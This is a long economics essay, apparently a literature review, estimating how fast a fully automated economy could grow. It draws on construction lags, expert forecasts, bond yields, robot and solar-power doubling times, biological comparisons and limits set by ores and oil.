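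Lead times alone would probably not stop an expansion. At a growth rate of 0.59, a two-year delay makes capital effectively 3.3 times as expensive, which an economy could afford for an input as small as chips. It could also use older kinds of chip, which are much easier to make, for many purposes. And if AI algorithms keep doubling in efficiency every year, the number of people whose work the same chips could do would also double every year, though Binder's assumption of fixed technology excludes this gain.

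A harder problem would arise if chip output couldn't double yearly at any price, for instance because the few firms that make lithography machines took years to teach their methods to new suppliers. AI that could do every job would presumably shorten the teaching, since one trained system can be copied. The most serious gap in the engineering case is that nobody has worked out how fast the whole chip supply chain could copy itself.

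Governments could also slow growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a June 2023 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how much this would matter. Clancy lists rules that would apply to an AI-run business in the United States: planning permission and environmental assessments for new buildings, clinical trials for drugs, and licences for lawyers, engineers and plumbers. He expects legislators to adapt these rules eventually, at the pace of democratic politics.

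Tamay Besiroglu, of Epoch AI, agrees that regulation has held back nuclear energy and human genetic modification, but doubts that these are good precedents, because neither offered a chance to multiply a country's output. He adds that the cost of training an AI model of a given ability was falling by about 60% a year. At that pace, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and a government would need extraordinary surveillance to prevent it. This argument works better for software than for industry, because a steelworks is much easier for a government to find than a program on a private computer.

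The effect of permits depends on how officials grant them. If a permit adds a fixed delay to every project, it works like a longer construction lag. With a two-year lag for structures, Binder's rate was still 0.46 before mining costs, so output would double about every year and a half. This loosely supports the claim in the summary of Moorhouse's interview that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. But if officials approve only a certain number of power stations or a certain area of land each year, the economy can add only that much each year, and growth stops being exponential however productive the robots are.

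A country could also refuse full automation to protect jobs, avoid the dangers of AI or preserve its landscape. Binder thinks such refusals would slow growth but not prevent it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring one. If the United States gave them up, China might not. Even if both did, they would still have to stop everyone else. An economy with 1% of world output that grew at 0.59 per year would match today's world economy in less than eight years.

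That calculation shows how little it would take for one permissive country to matter, but it also assumes that the rest of the world would not intervene for eight years. The country would need ores, land and, at least at first, imported chips. So few companies can make advanced chips and the machines used to produce them that chips are a possible bottleneck, but this also makes refusal easier to enforce, because a small number of governments could cut off the supply. Governments can also act quickly. Binder mentions that the United States put export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking abilities. The controls did not last, which fits his view that restraint is hard to maintain.

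Slow adoption is a weaker limit on growth. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and firms may take years to reorganize around AI. Binder argues that this only postpones an industrial explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He is right about the growth rate eventually reached, but a delay of one or two decades can determine the correct growth forecast for a particular year.

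### What forecasters expect

In their *Asterisk* debate, Clancy and Besiroglu call growth explosive if it is at least ten times the average of the past century for at least a decade. Clancy takes this to mean 20% a year per person, which would make people six times richer in ten years. If AI automates the vast majority of tasks, Besiroglu gives such growth a 65% chance and Clancy gives it 10% to 20%. Besiroglu also thinks AI has about an 80% chance of matching human abilities this century. Multiplying his two numbers gives 52%, close to the even odds that he and Erdil published later the same year.

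Much of this gap comes from doubts about automation, though both men were supposed to assume advanced AI. Clancy mainly argues that countless small obstacles will keep machines from taking over particular tasks. Robots may be hard to build, many jobs produce no data to learn from, crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress, and audiences want to see human performers. He accepts that growth would feed on itself "if machines really can do everything". Besiroglu replies that effort would overcome many of these obstacles. For example, engineers who now test one rocket design a year could test a hundred at once and learn about as much as they would from a long series of single tests.

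Clancy argues persuasively that the obstacles add up, and that Besiroglu's case needs several uncertain guesses to be right at once. However, most of Clancy's examples concern research, entertainment and professional services, which bear more on living standards than on how fast steelworks and robot factories can multiply. Besiroglu ends by recommending a probability between 25% and 75%, which is wide but reasonable given the quality of the arguments.

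Three years later, professional forecasters still expected little change. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Each respondent predicted American GDP growth, first using their own view of AI and then assuming rapid progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and matches their current cost and reliability. The table shows median forecasts of yearly growth for 2045–2049. The last column gives the range from the typical 10th-percentile forecast to the typical 90th-percentile forecast.

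| Group | Own view of AI | Rapid progress | Range with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14%. No group's median forecast was close to 30% growth, even with rapid progress. Some individual AI experts predicted growth well above 10%, but the survey's pooled results group all growth above 10% together, so they don't show how likely respondents considered 30%.

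The economists gave reasons similar to Clancy's, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's plain-language summary of the survey. They expected firms to adopt AI slowly and unevenly, and power stations, data centres and robot factories to take years to build. Several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%. Among those with the highest forecasts, some expected a burst of scientific breakthroughs, and others wondered whether industry in space would count towards American GDP.

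The respondents were imagining a different economy from the one in Binder's calculation, so their forecasts do not contradict it. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% now. That economy would still be far from full automation. Karger and colleagues had told respondents that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation or habit might delay its use. The forecast of 3.5% therefore mainly reflects an expectation that capable machines will not replace most workers by mid-century.

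Karger and colleagues also examined why the economists' growth forecasts varied. Different expectations about AI progress accounted for 0.3% of the total variation in the forecasts for both 2030 and 2050. Different views of how a given level of AI progress would affect growth accounted for 16.1% for 2030 and 19.4% for 2050. Nearly all the rest of the variation for 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty. These results contradict Cunningham's (2025) earlier conclusion that people disagree mainly about AI and not about economics.

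The result is weaker evidence on explosive growth than it looks. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two economists who both assumed rapid progress could still picture very different machines. Their category of economic effects also includes whether firms adopt AI at all. Suppose one economist expects full automation in 2040 followed by 50% growth, and another expects the same machines to sit mostly unused. They disagree about whether full automation arrives, but their disagreement would be classified as one about economics. Separating the two questions would require asking how fast output would grow if machines already did all the work, which Karger and colleagues did not do.

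### What bond yields imply

Investors bet large sums on the future, so interest rates offer a check on what people say in surveys. Rearranged, Ramsey's rule reads

r = ρ + ηg

If people expect to be much richer later, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates. With ρ = 0.01, η = 1 and ordinary growth of 2% a year, the interest rate after inflation should be about 3%. If everybody were instead certain of 2% growth for twenty years, followed by 30% growth for ten, a thirty-year bond should pay about 11% a year above inflation.

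Thirty-year American government bonds with protection against inflation paid only about 2.5% in 2025, so investors were clearly not certain of explosive growth, but they may still have thought it possible. In the same example, a 10% chance of the explosive decade raises the bond's yield only from 3.0% to 3.3%, and a 50% chance raises it to 5.0%. The effect is small because money matters most to people in the future where they stay relatively poor, so the bond's price depends mainly on that future. Yields near 2.5% are hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of explosive growth within thirty years, but we can't tell from them whether investors put the chance at zero or at Clancy's 10%.

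The rule also assumes that bondholders would share in the growth. A worker who expects AI to take their job while somebody else owns the machines has reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. Fear of a catastrophe would push rates up, since people who may not live to spend their savings demand more interest to lend them.

Andrews and Farboodi found that American bond yields fell around the release of new AI models, most of them proprietary. We would instead expect yields to rise if each release made investors more confident of explosive growth. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended this work to models that anyone can download and modify, and found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions for open and proprietary releases. The pattern was similar for inflation-protected bonds, so a change in expected inflation is unlikely to explain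 it. Because the two movements partly cancel, he thinks the combined effect of AI releases on bond yields may be smaller than the earlier work implied.

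## The fastest doubling that machines, organisms and physics allow

Binder's main estimates of the maximum growth rate range from 0.59 to 2 per year, using only production methods that factories use now or have used since 1947. A fully automated economy would probably invent better methods. Estimates of how fast factories using those methods could multiply start from rougher evidence, such as the price of a robot, the energy in a solar panel or the breeding rate of fruit flies, because there are no such factories to survey yet.

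### From coached workers to robot factories

In their Forethought essay, Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. A worker might wear a camera and microphone, and an AI system would watch and explain each step. In the second, robots replace these workers, and factories can build more factories without human help. In the third, machines of molecular size build almost anything that physics allows.

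Davidson and Hadshar expect the first stage to raise physical output about tenfold, but only once. Coaching could bring average workers close to the best, who produce 1.5 to 2 times the average in studies of single firms. Better planning could bring average firms up to the level of top firms, raising output about threefold. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Together these gains would multiply output by twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten.

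The factor of three for better-run firms looks too high. Some firms do better because they own better equipment, which other firms would have to build to match them. Binder's own assumption about AI management would add less than 20% to output. We also can't simply multiply the factors. A workforce that is twice as large and twice as skilled still shares the same furnaces and presses, and ten times as many cars need about ten times as much steel.

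For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long robots and factories would take to double in number with today's physical technology. American manufacturers owned about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. If all of that added value were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that running day and night would more than make up for the cost of replacing the workers, and that superhuman management could shorten the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. (The essay prints billions instead of trillions and inverts the ratio, but the result is right.) The calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers, which Binder's input-output tables include.

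Their other method starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But robots would cost that little only if their makers could spread the cost of a factory over many years. If the number of robots doubles every year, most of the factories have to be new, and their cost is spread over far fewer robots. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

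Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, though both include large adjustments based on judgement. The essay's appendix ends by suggesting "a few years" instead, and the essay describes itself as a rough research note.

### What robots could earn and what they could build

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, reached a similar figure on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He starts from the car industry, which makes more than 60 million vehicles a year. If it switched to making the same weight of robots, it could build about a billion human-sized ones a year, which allows 90 kilograms per robot if a car weighs 1.5 tonnes. People would do the work that early robots couldn't, with AI systems guiding them through their phones.

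Shulman then asks how soon the robots could replace themselves. A good industrial robot costs around $50,000, and one that worked nonstop at the level of the best factory workers might do several hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year, earning back its price in months. He points out that the physical return could differ from this financial return. An industry that doubles every year can't spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production, so its capital costs per robot rise about tenfold. He expects mass production, better designs and no longer having to pay wages to reduce costs by roughly as much. The number of robots could then double in less than a year, and later in a few months.

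This conclusion depends on two rough factors of ten cancelling. If costs fell only threefold, robots would take considerably longer to double. Wages are also a poor measure of what robots can build. A robot earns as much as a skilled worker only while skilled labor is scarce. Once billions of robots can do the same work, each one earns less even though it welds as many parts as before. Estimates based on wages are therefore more useful early in an expansion than later.

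*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of self-copying technology, describes a plant where robots built robots, which the Japanese company Fanuc opened in January 1981. The plant cost $38 million, and Fanuc expected it to make $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year with only 100 supervisory staff. These figures suggest that the plant could pay for a copy of itself in six and a half months, but the $70 million also has to cover any parts and materials that Fanuc bought from suppliers. Fanuc planned to raise annual output to $300 million after five years, only about two doublings from the first year's level.

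A sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Manufacturers have already made tens of thousands of simpler humanoids, and growing from 100,000 to a billion in that time would mean doubling every 9 to 18 months. The sceptic and optimists such as Shulman disagree less about this growth rate than about when a suitable robot will exist.

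### Learning by building

Robots that become twice as easy to make can multiply twice as fast, if nothing else holds them back. Manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more, so Davidson and Hadshar ask how many times production has to double before costs halve. Studies of energy industries find between two and ten doublings, and studies of computer hardware and similar products find between one and two and a half. The figure for the whole economy is about three, but it counts doublings of research spending rather than production. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of one to five doublings.

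Suppose robots double in number once a year at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. After a little over five years there are 512 times as many robots, and the doubling time is down to six or seven weeks.

To see whether doubling times could fall to days, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how many robots the Earth could support. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet powered robots that each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, there could be 10^14 of them. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids so far, so cumulative production could grow a billionfold. If costs halved with every three doublings of production, the doubling time would fall to a few hours. It would fall to a few days if halving costs took five doublings, and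 to less than a second if it took one. Because the results vary so widely with this assumption, the method deserves little trust when extrapolated this far.

The billionfold growth is also misleading, because humanoid robots are a new product that depends on industries already operating on a huge scale. Steelworks, power stations and machine-tool makers have to multiply as well. People now use energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts (trillion watts). The 5% of sunlight in the essay's example is 10,000 terawatts, or about 500 times as much. If learning depends on the growth of industry as a whole, and energy use per unit of output stays the same, industry can double only about nine times. The table shows how much this matters, starting from a doubling time of one year.

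| Doublings of output that halve the doubling time | Growth needed to reach weekly doublings | Doubling time after 500-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52-fold | 18 hours |
| 3 | 140,000-fold | 6.6 weeks |
| 5 | 380 million-fold | 3.5 months |

Learning could therefore take an industry from doubling every year to doubling every few weeks or months before it ran into this energy limit. To double in days, it would have to learn faster than the whole economy has, or use much less energy per product. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a single type of equipment with a slow learning curve could hold back the rest. Construction delays, which matter more as growth speeds up, may also not shrink as fast as costs.

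### Energy payback

Every machine takes energy to make, and an economy can't build power plants faster than its existing ones supply the energy. Suppose a solar panel takes 600 megajoules to make and delivers 2 megajoules a day. Its energy payback time, T, is 300 days. If all the power goes into making new panels, each panel adds 1/300 of a panel per day, so the number of panels grows at

g = 1/T

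or about 1.2 per year. It doubles in 0.693 × 300, or 208 days. The doubling is quicker than the payback because new panels start work at once. If an economy gets all its energy from such panels and can't reduce the energy it needs per unit of output, it can't grow faster for long, even if everything else is free.

In Part 4 of his series, Binder uses the American input-output tables to calculate payback times for whole industries. For steel, he calculates how much steel is needed, directly and through suppliers, to add capacity for one more tonne a year. If robots replace workers, plants run day and night and there are no offices, steel and machine tools each have payback times of less than a month. In an economy that runs on electricity from today's solar panels, power generation has a payback time of 1.57 years, which limits growth to 0.64 per year. Energy is by far the tightest limit,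 so he looks for a power system that could copy itself much faster.

Better chemistry can't help much, because thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning iron ore into iron. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and this has hardly changed in decades. But engineers can use far less material. Ordinary solar panels contain heavy glass and metal so that they can last 25 years outdoors. If power capacity doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts one year is good enough.

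Binder's panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, a little more than office paper. Robots would unroll it across the ground and fix it with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well, capture the sunlight. Each is half a micrometre thick, about a hundredth of the width of a hair. In a sunny place the film would average 40 watts per square metre over day and night. Making it would take about 4 megajoules per square metre, so it would need just over a day to generate the energy used to make the film itself.

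Most of the energy goes into the equipment that moves the electricity. Binder assumes that power travels 1,000 kilometres through aluminium cables on steel towers. He chooses iron-air batteries to supply power at night. These turn iron ore into metal as they charge and rust it again as they discharge. They lose about 45% of the energy they store, but the ore costs almost nothing. The table gives the energy needed to build enough of each part to deliver one watt on average.

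| Part of the system | Megajoules per watt | Days of payback |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Wiring, converters and transmission | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

With batteries, the payback time would be 4.3 days if factories used the power where the panels captured it, 10.4 days if cables carried it 1,000 kilometres, and 28 days if they carried it 3,000 kilometres. Without batteries, the 1,000-kilometre figure would rise to 12.3 days, because the cables would have to be thick enough for the midday peak but would carry nothing at night.

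### Adding delays and factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow growth of 35 per year, or a doubling every week. But that growth rate ignores the delay between using energy and getting the first power back. Copper refining takes about a week, for example, and a panel that robots install at sunset delivers nothing until morning. The energy-weighted average delay in Binder's design is 2.4 days if all the factories stand next to each other. With that delay, the formula used for construction lags gives growth of 29 per year.

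The factories that make the panels and cables also take energy to build. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because the energy used to build a smelter is spread over decades of production. In an economy that grows at rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old. If g is 0.1 per day, the average smelter has been running for ten days, so the energy used to build it is spread over only ten days of production.

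Aluminium shows how this enters the calculation. A smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules (trillion joules) to build and makes aluminium containing 62 terajoules of energy a year, so it has to run for 16 days to handle as much energy as it took to build. The aluminium in the power system accounts for about 3 days of the original payback time. The cell therefore adds 3 × 16 × g days, or nearly 5 days if g is 0.1 per day. Binder makes the same estimate for all 36 processes in the supply chain. The total payback time becomes 10.4 + 154g days, and growth is one divided by that:

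g = 1/(10.4 + 154g)

A growth rate of 0.054 per day solves this equation. At that rate, the factories add about 8 days to the payback time, and the power system doubles every 13 days. The doubling time rises to 16 days after including the time it takes to build the factories.

| Costs included | Growth limit (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Power system alone | 35 | 7 days |
| Power system with delays | 29 | 9 days |
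| Power system and factories | 20 | 13 days |
| Power system and factories, with delays | 16 | 16 days |

These figures still assume that materials move between neighbouring factories without delay. When Binder adds a delay of up to twelve days at every step for transport or waiting, the doubling times for his four designs, with and without batteries or long cables, stay between about ten days and a month.

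### How much of the design exists

Binder developed the design with help from Claude, which also estimated how light each factory could be and how quickly robots could build it. Most plants would take two to three weeks to build, and aluminium smelters up to five. If every plant in the supply chain took 168 days, as Tesla's in Shanghai did, with the energy spread evenly over that time, the same equations would give a doubling time of about a month. Binder also calculates a doubling time of 32 days, before construction delays, for factories that need as much capital as today's. With both changes, the doubling time would be roughly two months. The result is fairly robust to pessimism about the factories, provided that the parts they make work as planned.

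Some of those parts are unproven. Small perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but nobody makes them at scale, and water quickly damages perovskite. Binder's film has to survive a year outdoors behind layers of aluminium oxide about a micrometre thick. To keep energy use down, manufacturers would have to deposit these layers by a faster method than the one they now use for flexible electronics.

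If the panels lasted only three months, the economy would hardly be affected, because at a doubling time of 16 days, panels older than that would make up only about 2% of the total. The batteries are a greater concern because they rely on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the catalyst failed after three weeks, the batteries would last little more than one doubling. Binder could switch to simpler catalysts, but this would reduce the batteries' efficiency from about 55% to 50%.

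Binder thinks nuclear and fossil-fuel power plants could also generate as much energy as it took to build them within days or weeks, if engineers reduced them to the physical minimum. He chooses solar because reactors take a long time to build, and fossil fuels run out and produce carbon dioxide. His solar design would need scarce elements such as caesium, iodine and tin, which could limit its size.

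If making every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, his system with batteries and long cables would have a payback time of 3.4 days. Better chemistry couldn't shorten that any further, but a lighter design could. The 16-day figure therefore describes how fast an economy could grow if it depended on one particular energy system that might work, rather than a limit on all possible technology.

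### What organisms show

Living things copy themselves much faster than any proposed power system would. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes when they have plenty of food. According to Binder, the fastest algae and cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, double every couple of hours in good conditions. Shulman says the fastest cyanobacteria take about a day. Even if the slower figure is right, physics allows a solar-powered system to copy itself in about a day.

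Davidson and Hadshar worry that bacteria are too simple to build an industrial economy, so they look at animals with brains. A female fruit fly can lay up to 100 eggs a day, and the young become adults in a week, so in ideal conditions two flies could become about 200 in eight days. Rat populations double in about six weeks. They conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks, and call this an upper bound on the speed of doubling.

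Robots could in principle copy themselves faster than flies do, because nothing suggests that evolution found the fastest possible way for a machine to copy itself. "Upper bound" is therefore the wrong term for the flies' rate. Flies also don't prove that robots could be as fast, because flies don't have to do what robots do. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman uses biology more cautiously, as evidence that the maximum replication speed is much higher than today's industry reaches.

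Algae multiply quickly partly because they avoid most of what slows down Binder's design. They float among their raw materials, absorb light where they use it and build themselves from carbon compounds at ordinary temperatures. They don't smelt metal or move electricity across a country. When Binder leaves out batteries and long cables, his system takes 1.7 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it, not far from Shulman's figure for cyanobacteria. The gap between biology and industry comes largely from the things industry has to do besides copying itself, such as storing and transmitting electricity.

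Fast-growing organisms are a useful comparison for economic growth only if they produce something that industry can use. Suppose engineers could breed insects that multiplied like fruit flies and then merged into large animals that could operate machinery. The supply of skilled manual labor could then double every few days, but these workers would still need tools from steelworks and chip factories, and food that people or machines would have to grow. Shulman points out that setting up ideal growing conditions takes equipment, and that collecting cyanobacteria from water is difficult.

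Control is another difficulty. Shulman doubts that biologically grown brains could receive copies of existing AI systems, because each brain grows its own connections, while computer chips of the same type can run identical copies of a program. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that self-copying machines might take instructions from AI systems, or have an instinct to stop multiplying and start building more complex machines. No known organism can switch on demand from multiplying to building with steel, glass or silicon.

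In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would copy themselves and migrate to places where people could harvest them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts his calculation that one plant reproducing every year would become more than a billion in 30 years. The difficulty was always designing a machine that could make all its own parts from what it found around it.

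### Building with molecules

In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2015) summarized, the engineer Eric Drexler described a different way to use molecular machines, in nanofactories that would assemble hard materials from small molecules in a dry environment. Simple devices made from biological molecules would build more advanced devices, which would build still more advanced ones, until some could build a nanofactory. Davidson and MacAskill call production with nanofactories atomically precise manufacturing and describe it as the last phase of an industrial explosion.

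Small machines could be fast because each movement covers a tiny distance and they have a large surface for their size through which to take in material. If nanofactories could make their own power supply as well, they might avoid the large smelters and long cables that slow Binder's system.

Researchers disagree about whether molecular machines that copy themselves can work at all. In *Drexler Smalley Debate*, the chemist Richard Smalley doubted that mechanical fingers could place atoms one by one, because the fingers would be too thick and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed this, and that his machines would instead hold reactive molecules in position and let ordinary chemistry join them. That answers the objection to moving single atoms, but it doesn't show that machines can do the chemistry reliably enough to copy themselves.

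*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes a later attempt. In the early 2000s, a group around the researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started working toward a machine that would build diamond-like structures molecule by molecule. The essay warns that forces behave so differently at this scale that the obstacles may be insurmountable in practice. Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but cells work in water with soft, flexible parts. A dry nanofactory would need different chemistry and different sources of material, so cells are only partial evidence that one could work. Shulman expects engineers to surpass biology in some ways but prefers not to rely on nanotechnology in his argument.

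Even working nanofactories would face some of the same energy constraints. Binder argues that if they stored power overnight and sent it across a country, they would need batteries and cables, and would still take weeks to double. If they did everything locally, the thickness of their solar panels would limit how fast they could double, and he can't rule out doublings every few days.

### Smaller workshops

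Ordinary machine tools may also multiply faster if engineers make them smaller. Carl Feynman's *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) describes a metal box about a metre across that contains a small robot, a lathe, a milling machine and other tools at one-fifth normal size. Given steel, electronics and electricity, the machine builds a copy of itself.

Feynman estimates that a machinist would need about a year to make all the tools in a full-sized machine shop. If a cutting tool moves at the same speed but every part is one-fifth as long, each cut takes a fifth of the time. Working around the clock gives another factor of four. He then doubles the result because the robot would be clumsier than a person:

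1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year

The box would therefore copy itself in about five weeks. It would make only small parts, each 1/125 of the normal weight, but it could build a slightly larger box, which could build a larger one still. Feynman suggests multiplying the boxes at the smallest size and building larger machines only at the end, since larger machines take longer to copy.

The principle holds for cutting metal, but not every process speeds up when it shrinks, and Feynman mentions electric motors and ovens as exceptions. Molten steel loses heat faster in small batches, so he guesses that a steelworks needs to melt at least a cubic metre at a time. Chip factories would gain nothing, because they already work with features far smaller than any lathe could make.

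Electronics are the greater problem. In Feynman's plan, each new box needs a "starter pack" of about a kilogram from outside. If the factories that make the packs double only once a year, the boxes can't keep doubling every five weeks, even if they can cut steel fast enough. Readers replied that he had underestimated the problem of electronics. Steel makes up 92% of a box's weight in his estimate, but much less of the effort, because the electronics are so much harder to make.

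The software may take longer to develop than the design suggests. One reader of *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* described a company that had tried for more than a decade to fully automate its machining. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without help, but it still needed people. Better AI might replace them, but a self-copying box would need to work for a month without interruption.

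### Could the rest of industry keep up?

Fast economic growth requires more than a fast-growing energy supply. If Binder's power system works, energy wouldn't prevent an economy from doubling in about 16 days, but something else might. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but that robots, vehicles and chips might not, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from basic physics.

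In an economy that doubles every 16 days, a growth rate of 16 per year, each day between paying for something and using it raises its effective cost by about 4%. An advanced chip now spends roughly three months in the factory, which would make it about 55 times as expensive. If the chip factory took a year to build, its effective cost would rise about 9 million-fold. Such an economy would therefore have to make chips by much quicker methods or do without new factories of this kind. Binder's design already uses ordinary silicon in its power converters because crystals of silicon carbide, the better material, grow too slowly.

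His input-output tables suggest roughly how fast today's industry could grow. With no construction delays, no offices, and robots in place of workers, the economy could grow at 1.15 per year. Free energy would raise this only to about 1.5, a doubling every five and a half months, because steelworks, machine shops and other makers of capital goods would then set the limit. To double every 16 days, they would have to multiply about eleven times as fast as the tables allow, and nobody has designed a whole supply chain that could do it.

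## How long growth could continue on Earth

The Earth's fixed amount of ore, land or cooling capacity limits how large output can get, whether it doubles every year or every 16 days. Construction lags and energy payback limit only how fast it grows.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper about self-improving AI, sets out how different limits change a growth curve. A cap on the growth rate leaves steady exponential growth. A cap on the amount an economy can add each year, such as a fixed quota of building permits, leaves a straight line. A cap on total size flattens the curve, and the paper models this with a brake that is tiny at first and dominates near the cap. For ordinary exponential growth, the result is

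growth rate = g × (1 − A/M)

where A is the size of the economy and M is the largest size it can reach. At an eighth of M, the economy still grows at seven-eighths of its full rate, though M is only three doublings away. A cap on size may therefore give little warning. Raising the cap also helps less than we might expect, because a cap a thousand times higher allows only ten more doublings.

### Ores

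A metal's reserves are the ore that companies could mine at a profit today. Its resources also include deposits that cost too much to mine now and, in some estimates, deposits that nobody has found yet. When reserves run out, the metal therefore usually gets more expensive before it becomes unobtainable. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts copper reserves at 980 million tonnes, about 43 years of mining at today's pace. Known copper resources are about 2.1 billion tonnes, and estimates that include undiscovered deposits reach 5 or 6 billion.

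Mining metal gets more expensive over time because miners take the richest ore first. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% today. When ore contains half as much metal, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so Binder assumes it needs about twice as much equipment.

His main calculation already doubles the capital that mining and drilling need, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70 per year before accounting for construction lags. Growth falls to 0.50 with five times as much capital, 0.32 with ten times and 0.17 with twenty times. Most of the slowdown comes from oil and gas. If only copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need twenty times as much capital, growth is still 0.75.

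Binder also estimates how much more capital mines would need per tonne of each metal as the economy grows.

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rare earths and platinum-group metals | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Over the first few doublings, he expects poorer metal ores to lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year. That seems reasonable, since an economy that builds machines needs far more steel than anything else, and iron ore is plentiful.

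But a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings, and there may not be enough copper even for that. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper and still use nearly all of it. Having ten times as much in use would take another 7.2 billion tonnes, more than the highest estimate of resources. Binder warns that his cost estimates are probably unreliable here. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are scattered inside common minerals instead of forming grains that a mill can separate. Extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

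The economy could use less copper instead. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper. Other metals are harder to replace. Magnets that work at high temperatures need dysprosium, a rare earth that occurs mixed with others in fixed proportions. To get enough of it, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths and throw most of them away.

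Known resources of iron ore exceed 800 billion tonnes, and mines extract about 2.5 billion tonnes a year. At a thousand times that rate, even these resources would last only about four months. The economy would then have to process ordinary rock, which is about 8% aluminium and 5% iron. Neither metal has a barrier like copper's, so costs would rise steadily, without a sudden jump.

The lightweight solar power system that Binder designed to copy itself within weeks would use up some rarer elements sooner. The table shows how many million tonnes of each it would need to supply 100, 1,000 or 6,000 terawatts (TW). People now use about 20 TW.

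| Element | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.3 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.2 | – |
| Iodine | 9 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 | – |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |

At 100 TW, the system would need more caesium and iodine than world reserves contain. At 1,000 TW, its demand for tin and nickel would also exceed reserves, and at 6,000 TW so would its demand for copper, iron and lead. Iodine is the least worrying of these, because seawater contains an enormous amount. Engineers could probably design panels without caesium, but nobody has shown that they would work as well as panels with it.

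These figures count the material in the system only once. When the system stops growing, parts that last one year still need replacing every year, so it can keep running only by recycling almost all its material. *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (2026) argues that recycling is the long-run limit on industry, because purifying scattered material takes energy and sunlight is spread thinly.

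### Oil, coal and electricity

Unlike metals, which stay in use after people mine them, fuel can be burned only once. Binder estimates that people have extracted 1,572 billion barrels of oil and could still recover about 1,500 billion. Roughly a third of past use, or 500 billion barrels, went into building the machines, roads and buildings that exist today. An economy four times as large would need three more sets of these, which would take all the remaining oil and leave none for transport. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, the economy would reach that size in less than two and a half years.

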